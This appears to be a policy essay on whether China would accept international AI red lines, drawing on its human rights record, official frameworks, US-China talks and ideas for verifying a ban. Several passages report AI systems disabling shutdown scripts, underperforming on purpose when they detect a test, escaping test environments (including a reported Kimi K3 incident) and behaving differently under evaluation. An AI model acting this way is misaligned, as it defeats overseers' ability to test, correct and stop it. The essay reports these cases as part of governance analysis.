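Chinese officials have talked about keeping AI under human control since at least 2023, when Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also wanted governments to keep improving their measures to "forestall loss of control".

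An endorsement from Xi matters because Chinese officials look to the top leader's speeches for guidance. But safety was only one of the speech's four themes and came after innovation, and all the new commitments were about spreading AI. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and offered 30 countries a Chinese system for weather warnings. He did not propose stopping or delaying any kind of AI.

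Campaigners sometimes read more into such statements than they contain. CeSIA and The Future Society count China's premier, Li Qiang, among the leaders who support binding international guardrails. But in the July 2025 speech that MIRI quotes, Li asked for a global framework with "broad consensus" as soon as possible, and such a framework need not be binding. MIRI's collection of encouraging remarks also leaves out the occasions when Chinese officials objected to limits.

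Beijing also has selfish reasons for concern. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. Chen's warning gives China a reason to want limits on American companies, and the Kimi incident suggests Chinese ones need them too.

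### A standard that companies can ignore

The most detailed official Chinese account of loss of control is in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published on 14 September. The committee worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the government's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

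TC260's warnings have become more concrete with each edition. In 2024 it said future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In 2025 it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

The 2026 edition also covers what models have reportedly already done. Some disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, some deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and some broke out of a test environment into real computer systems. TC260 sees signs that AI is beginning to improve itself and questions whether people can foresee and control where this leads.

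The Global Call's organisers worry about some of the same dangers, but TC260 responds by grading risks and matching safeguards to them, and it calls promoting innovation the "first priority" of AI governance. On catastrophic risks, it asks for research into guidelines that everyone could accept. It also brings a trade dispute into China's case about safety by listing export controls by "individual countries", clearly meaning the United States, as a risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

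Companies have no legal duty to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese legal scholar, explains in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. This gives it more influence than a purely private standard would have, especially since companies in China rarely defy their regulator. The interviewer said the framework draws "red lines" for downloading and using open models, but these are domestic rules of conduct that other governments have not agreed to.

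### Rules with legal force

China does have binding rules on AI, and it adopted them earlier than most countries. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to keep it from producing content that the government considers subversive. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video. The authorities can use these rules to stop a product, but the rules mainly control the content AI produces for the public and don't address whether a model could escape its developer's control.

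In May 2026, China's internet regulator and other authorities issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. These come closer to the campaign's concerns. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a danger. They are more specific than Xi's speech, but Chinese guidelines usually carry no penalties of their own. They also direct developers to manage a dangerous agent, whereas a red line would forbid them to build or release it.

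China may also pass a broader AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that the country was speeding up its research into AI legislation. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, already commits the state to better monitoring of AI risks, but only in general terms.

### Talks with Washington

China's clearest commitment so far came from direct talks with the United States. At a meeting in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. CeSIA and The Future Society cite this as a red line that both countries already accept. The commitment was easy to make because neither leader wanted to give AI that decision. They signed no treaty, and their understanding does not provide for inspections. It also does not cover AI that analyses warnings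 of an attack or recommends a response, although such a system could strongly influence the leader who decides.

After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, according to *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026). At a second summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Such a channel can help the two sides warn each other about an accident, but it doesn't limit what either may build.

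Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Such an agreement would go well beyond the nuclear understanding. But no written statement released after the talks includes it, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a mission in advance.

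Washington was at least as reluctant as Beijing to go further. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Campaigners on Tibet or Xinjiang could usually count on some American support, at least in public, but a campaign for global AI rules has to persuade the American government too.

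Beijing has been less receptive to proposals from American companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI models, and said it would require China's cooperation. The Global Times attacked Anthropic's calls for a slowdown as a Cold War tactic. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" (The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026)). Su does not speak for the Chinese government, which could reject Anthropic's plan and still accept one negotiated between governments. But Chinese officials could reasonably distrust a plan that would slow everyone down while American companies are ahead.

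### The UN and an organisation in Shanghai

China wants governments to negotiate AI rules at the UN. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussions there about a new international institution. In April 2026, sixteen Chinese scientific associations also asked for a governing body under the UN and warned of AI that copies itself or escapes. The China Association for Science and Technology announced their appeal (Jiang 2026, *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework*). The Communist Party leads that association, so the appeal is probably better evidence of official policy than of independent opinion among scientists.

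The UN suits Beijing because every government has a vote in the General Assembly, and most developing countries are more worried about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping countries obtain the skills, equipment and data to use AI (known as capacity-building). That December, China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends at the UN to promote the same goal. China has built a group of sympathetic governments around a benefit it can offer them, much as it did with its human rights resolutions on development.

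China has also created its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement with China to establish it. They include Russia, as well as Pakistan and Kazakhstan, which both voted against debating Xinjiang in 2022. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng and Chan quote, sees the organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains and includes Japan, Britain and India. TC260 wants the new organisation to help produce a global framework with wide support. The organisation could one day adopt safety rules, but the United States and its closest allies probably wouldn't accept them.

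Chinese proposals on AI also repeat the sovereignty argument. The *Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Shanghai conference released in 2025, calls the technology "an international public good" (Xinhua, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) and lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles. The sixteen associations defended each country's right to choose policies that suit its own conditions. In his speech, Xi more pointedly opposed the "overstretching" of national security, a longstanding Chinese complaint about American restrictions on technology.

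In human rights disputes, Beijing invokes sovereignty mainly to reject outside interference. On AI, it also invokes sovereignty to demand that no country deny others the means to develop the technology. A prohibition that applied equally to everyone would fit this position fairly well, but foreign inspections or rules on how a government may use AI on its own citizens would fit much less well.

### What China has already accepted

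The table compares six of the campaign's examples with the closest official Chinese position.

| Possible red line | Closest Chinese position | Form |
|---|---|---|
| AI deciding on a nuclear launch | Humans must control the decision (2024) | Point affirmed by Xi and Biden at a meeting, which each government reported separately |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Ban on a narrow class of weapons (since 2018) | Diplomatic proposal |
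| AI that copies or improves itself without permission | A risk to monitor and prevent (2024 to 2026) | Voluntary framework |
| AI that people cannot shut down | Humans must have a "stop button" (2023) | Speech |
| AI that poses as a human | Labels on AI-generated content (2025) | Binding rules |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Rejected for AI (2021) | UNESCO recommendation |

A narrow definition can remove much of a commitment's content. Since 2018, China has said at UN weapons talks that it favours banning fully autonomous lethal weapons. But under its definition, a weapon counts as fully autonomous only if it cannot be stopped once it starts and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could accept the ban and still develop drones that choose their own targets.

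UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI is the best available case of China accepting a limit that would affect how it governs. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021. CeSIA and The Future Society describe it as an explicit call to prohibit AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and cite it as proof that governments can agree on red lines. The actual wording, that AI "should not be used" for these purposes, is slightly weaker. UNESCO asks members to report on progress but cannot penalise them. The text also doesn't define mass surveillance, so a government can endorse it and describe its own cameras as ordinary policing.

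Chinese police continued to monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang after 2021. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who wanted help planning a tool to track the travel of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had built the tool.

China's use of social scoring is harder to judge because many foreign accounts exaggerated it. The country's social credit system consists mostly of records on companies and blacklists of people who ignore court judgments, although some cities have awarded residents points for good behaviour. China never gave every citizen a single score calculated by AI. In March 2025 the party and government issued new guidelines to develop the system further.

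The government has restricted some uses of facial recognition. Under rules that took effect in June 2025, businesses may not require a face scan to verify identity if another method would work, and nobody may install the technology in places such as hotel rooms or public toilets. Many Chinese people had complained about these practices, and nothing suggests that the UNESCO recommendation prompted the change. The rules still allow facial recognition in public places when it is necessary for public security, the same justification Beijing gives for its surveillance in Xinjiang.

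## What does the human rights record predict for AI red lines?

In the human rights cases, Chinese leaders gave way most easily when a demand threatened neither the party's control nor China's independence from foreign rivals. If they treat AI the same way, a red line's chances will depend mainly on what Beijing would have to give up. The proposals fall into three groups:

- **Limits on social control** would stop governments from using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring.
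- **Limits on shared dangers** would prohibit things that could hurt China as badly as anyone else. Examples are AI that people can no longer correct or shut down (loss of control), AI that helps design pathogens, and AI that decides on a nuclear launch.
- **Limits on the race** would cap the computing power or the abilities of the most advanced systems, which could settle whether China or the United States leads.

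Some proposals belong to two groups. A cap on computing power, for example, may be meant to prevent loss of control, but it would also affect who leads in AI.

People who write about AI agreements with China usually draw lessons from nuclear arms control, not human rights campaigns. The forecasts for the three groups are therefore inferences from the human rights cases, and the percentages are rough judgments.

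### Surveillance and social scoring

A campaign against AI surveillance would meet every obstacle that the Xinjiang campaign met. Chinese companies sell cameras and facial recognition systems to many governments. A ban would reduce China's exports and deprive those governments of tools they use, so they would have reason to side with Beijing even without loans or weapons. Chinese diplomats would call policing an internal matter, and state media could present the campaign as another Western attack over Xinjiang.

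Evidence would also be harder to find than it was for the camps. Researchers could see watchtowers on satellite images, but an image of a police data centre does not show whether police use its software to find stolen cars or to find Uyghurs. Campaigners would have to rely on leaks and procurement records, and few people inside China could safely help them.

The campaign for red lines may already be giving surveillance less attention. It still includes a ban on mass surveillance and social scoring among its examples. But the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reports that the same six dangers came up at every workshop the organisers held: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. Surveillance was not among them. Leaving it out would make an agreement with China more likely, but it would also remove the limit that matters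 most to the people the human rights campaigns tried to help.

Major powers other than China might also object. The organisers recount that in early 2026 the American developer Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War.

### Dangers that China shares

Beijing has much less reason to use its usual defences against a ban on shared dangers. No important Chinese industry depends on AI that designs pathogens or launches missiles, and a prohibition that binds every country does not single any of them out. Many governments already want some limits. In November 2025 a UN General Assembly committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia opposed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose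 UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

American and Chinese experts agree on a good deal. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared governance documents from the two countries and found several areas of overlap. After talks in Beijing in November 2025, NTI, an American group that works on nuclear and biological threats, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly called for stronger oversight where AI meets biotechnology. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

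Former US officials who have negotiated with Beijing are less hopeful about AI talks than people who take part in unofficial dialogues on AI safety. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former officials and six dialogue participants to rate twelve topics for official talks by importance and likelihood of progress. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using AI to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined the two ratings, the leading topics included AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear threats and the risks from non-state actors. The sample is tiny and came from Kimmel's own contacts and their referrals, but the gap between the groups is a useful warning, because the former officials have seen promising talks with China fail for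 reasons unrelated to the subject.

Both governments should find it easier to agree on a ban on helping terrorists make pathogens than on a ban on systems that people might not be able to shut down, even though both dangers are shared. Both governments would oppose a terrorist who used AI to make a pathogen, but loss of control would probably begin inside a leading AI company or an army, which each government relies on to stay ahead.

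Even a clear promise could turn out to be a tactical concession. In 2015 Xi Jinping and President Obama agreed that neither government would support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel describes that agreement as short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Hotlines can also fail. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defense secretary tried to call on the two militaries' crisis line, but the Chinese side did not connect the call.

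### Limits on who leads

China would resist a cap on AI development for reasons that have little to do with how it treats its critics. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. Kimmel points to nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing to match the United States instead of negotiating from a weaker position.

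The sovereignty argument also has more force here than in human rights disputes. A government that tortures prisoners breaks promises it has made in treaties, but no treaty obliges China to stay behind in technology. Many developing countries would probably sympathise with this argument. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes how Chinese diplomats are promoting Beijing's ideas on AI governance at the UN. A cap that reserved the best systems for two countries would be easy for those diplomats to argue against.

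At home, the party could present such a cap as hostile pressure, as it has already done with Dario Amodei's proposal for a slowdown. His September 2026 essay also asked Washington not to sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted action against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He wrote that the whole world, including the United States, would be in serious danger if China took the lead in AI, according to *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026). China's foreign ministry called this fearmongering. The state-backed Global Times said the real purpose was to curb China's AI, in an editorial quoted in *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

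The editorial did not address the safety argument, but the connection it drew with export controls was real. Amodei could answer that the chip restrictions would give American companies enough of a lead to slow down safely, but a Chinese reader has little reason to find that reassuring.

Salib and Goldstein want the United States to be ready to restrict trade with China unless China agrees to a mutual deal. This resembles Clinton's 1993 tariff threat, which Beijing stopped believing once American companies and allied governments opposed it. Companies might behave differently this time, since the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed Amodei's essay. But President Trump dismissed the proposal two days after it appeared, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese leaders would again have good reason to doubt a threat from a divided Washington.

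Offering China something in return for accepting red lines might work better than threatening it. China made many of its human rights concessions when it wanted something in return, such as entry to the World Trade Organization. The United States could similarly offer access to advanced American chips in a deal that limited both countries equally. Such a deal would require the United States to give up part of its lead, which no American government has offered to do.

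### Four predictions

| Proposed limit | Prediction up to the end of 2030 | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | China accepts no ban that lets outsiders examine its police systems | 97% | Foreign experts examine a Chinese police surveillance system under an international agreement |
| Shared dangers, in words | If the United States endorses a written ban on one of these dangers, China does too | 80% | The United States endorses such a ban and China still refuses a year later |
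| Shared dangers, with inspection | China does not let foreign inspectors into its data centres to check for banned AI | 85% | A single such inspection |
| The race with the United States | China accepts no cap that leaves American companies ahead | 95% | China signs a cap on computing power or capability while the United States still restricts chip sales to it |

The second prediction is conditional because a treaty could fail in Washington first, which would reveal little about China. The third is the most likely to be overturned by events. If an AI system caused a disaster inside China, its leaders might accept inspections they would refuse today. The human rights record contains no comparable shock, because repression never frightened the party the way a runaway AI system might.

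### From a demand to an inspection

A ban on AI that copies itself without permission shows where agreement would become difficult. Scientists made the demand first, when Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing in 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposes ruling out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves unless people expressly approve and help. The scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. That response did not commit China to anything. China's standards committee, TC260, later listed self-copying as a risk, but in a voluntary framework.

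Diplomats would then have to decide what to ban. A rule against AI that copies itself without permission would be easy to accept, since hardly any company wants its products to do that. The IDAIS statement and the Global Call go further and would rule out systems that are *able* to do so. A capable AI agent with access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, might be able to copy them to another computer. The leading American companies keep their weights secret, but many Chinese developers publish theirs, so an agent could download them. A strict ban might therefore stop Chinese companies from publishing their best models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing is using free models to win over the rest of the world. Chinese negotiators would probably push for the weaker rule.

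The meaning of "permission" would also cause trouble. If a company orders its AI to build a better successor, a human has authorised the improvement. The Global Call would allow this, but the IDAIS wording also requires human assistance. Companies in both countries would benefit from the Global Call's looser wording.

China could next write the ban into its regulations and require developers to test for self-copying before release. The Straits Times reported that China's standards already let developers commission safety assessments from outside bodies. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. A domestic rule would still be a small concession, because Chinese regulators would choose the assessors and decide what to publish.

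Other governments would want to see test results. Evaluators could test whether a model copies itself by putting it in a closed computer network with its weights within reach. The two countries could exchange methods for such tests without exchanging models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, has suggested that they share ways of testing whether models can deliberately evade human control. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and evaluators can't test a model that its developer has kept hidden.

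Only some form of inspection could deal with hidden models. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear inspection that AI researchers often confuse. In one, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert material from civilian nuclear programmes to weapons. In the other, rival states check each other's compliance with arms control treaties. A ban on self-copying AI would need both, because Washington would worry about the Chinese army as well as Chinese companies.

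*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows several methods from nuclear inspectors. Tamper-evident cameras could watch the chips in a data centre, and inspectors could compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms. Satellites could look for undeclared sites, though they would struggle to find a data centre that was underwater or otherwise well hidden. Self-copying is even harder to police than large-scale training, because training a leading model takes an enormous data centre but a single copy may run on one server.

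China would be most likely to raise the sovereignty objection over inspections. Inspectors might ask to enter buildings that also hold police or military records, and a refusal would look the same whether China was hiding a dangerous model or its surveillance of Uyghurs. The United States would have similar objections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that data centres running a government's classified networks would be politically difficult to inspect, and suggests monitoring the AI chips themselves instead. Monitoring chips would require fewer visits, since most of the power that data centres use is not used for AI, but somebody would still have to confirm that no unregistered chips existed.

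*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, tries to overcome mutual distrust by letting the United States and China each run its own verification. Both would receive all the evidence that the treaty's technical body collected, unfiltered. China would not have to fear that Americans controlled the findings, but it would still have to show them its facilities.

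Both the human rights record and the history of arms control would lead us to expect China to refuse inspections, so a refusal would not prove that the human rights record was the right guide. If China let inspectors into commercial AI laboratories but kept them out of police data centres, the main obstacle would appear to be the party's fear of losing control. If China offered much wider access in return for American chips, rivalry with the United States would be the better explanation.

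### Is human rights the wrong comparison?

The comparison could make campaigners for AI red lines too pessimistic, because AI endangers Chinese leaders in a way that jailing a dissident does not. Campaigners can appeal to the leaders' interest in their own survival, whereas human rights campaigners had to make them pay attention to other people's suffering. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice-premier, warned at the World Economic Forum that "reckless competition" between countries over AI could produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore (MIRI quotes the speech).

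Countries that share a fear of AI can still disagree about what to do. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Officials who think their own regulators can handle the danger have little reason to accept foreign regulators. Each country would also be better off if the other stopped developing AI while it continued its own work.

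Unlike the human rights campaigns against China, the campaign for AI red lines targets the United States as much as China. Both countries declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Campaigners can criticise both governments at once, which makes it harder for Chinese media to portray them as tools of Washington. Gruffydd-Jones's experiments on hostile pressure suggest that this should help the campaign.

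But American reluctance also makes it easier for Beijing to make promises. China can win credit for endorsing a treaty that it expects Washington to block, and never have to carry it out. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that after the May 2026 summit, Beijing announced the new AI dialogue as a formal result, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. The difference may have been accidental, but it let China look like the more willing partner before either side had agreed to any limit.

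Chinese experts who want AI safety also worry about how Americans use the term. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, accepts that advanced models pose real risks, but argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that terms such as "responsible scaling" have become tools of American industrial policy and give export controls "a respectable name". As long as the same American officials and companies ask for both safety and chip restrictions, even sympathetic Chinese scientists will struggle to separate the two.

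Scientists are nevertheless the campaign's best advantage over the human rights movement. Yi Zeng, for example, has argued for red lines against existential risks (Zeng, Guan and colleagues). Scientists like him can reach officials directly, so the campaign does not need the boomerang model, in which domestic groups recruit foreign allies to pressure their government. They resemble the Chinese weapons experts who supported the nuclear test ban, but in that case the other nuclear powers accepted the same limit.

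Chinese engineers face pressure in the other direction. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, wrote in a widely shared blog post that holding back would achieve nothing because other companies would keep developing their models (partly translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang 2026). He said he had "no choice" but to join the arms race, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI available to everyone. This is only one engineer's view, but many people in American companies reason the same way.

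The most hopeful argument is that technology could make intrusive inspections unnecessary. Dong thinks governments should stop waiting for trust and build ways to check each other first. Modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that a computer ran a particular computation without revealing the model's weights or data. Chinese and Western researchers took up the idea together in November 2026. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses methods based on oversight, proof and computing infrastructure, and says they vary in maturity. If an automatic record could replace a foreign inspector, the sovereignty objection would be much weaker.

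These verification tools are not ready. A treaty to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert (David (in Somerville), 2026). Beijing would find that kind of checking the hardest to accept. Panda and McKeon also caution that the main obstacle to nuclear verification has been political more than technical, and they expect the same for AI.

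The Soviet Union is the best reason not to rule out inspections in China. Like China, it was a secretive one-party state, and its objections to foreign inspectors held up arms control for much of the Cold War. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the first major agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote monitoring. But in 1987 Moscow accepted very intrusive inspections under a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. China could make a similar change, although the Soviet Union was a nuclear equal of the United States and had a leader who wanted reform.

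Companies might oppose inspections even if governments wanted them. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons, because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies guard their models at least as closely, and American ones could lobby Congress against a treaty that let Chinese inspectors into their data centres. That could help Beijing avoid inspections too, much as Boeing and other exporters helped it in the dispute over tariffs on Chinese goods, though the exporters were trying to protect their sales to China rather than their secrets.
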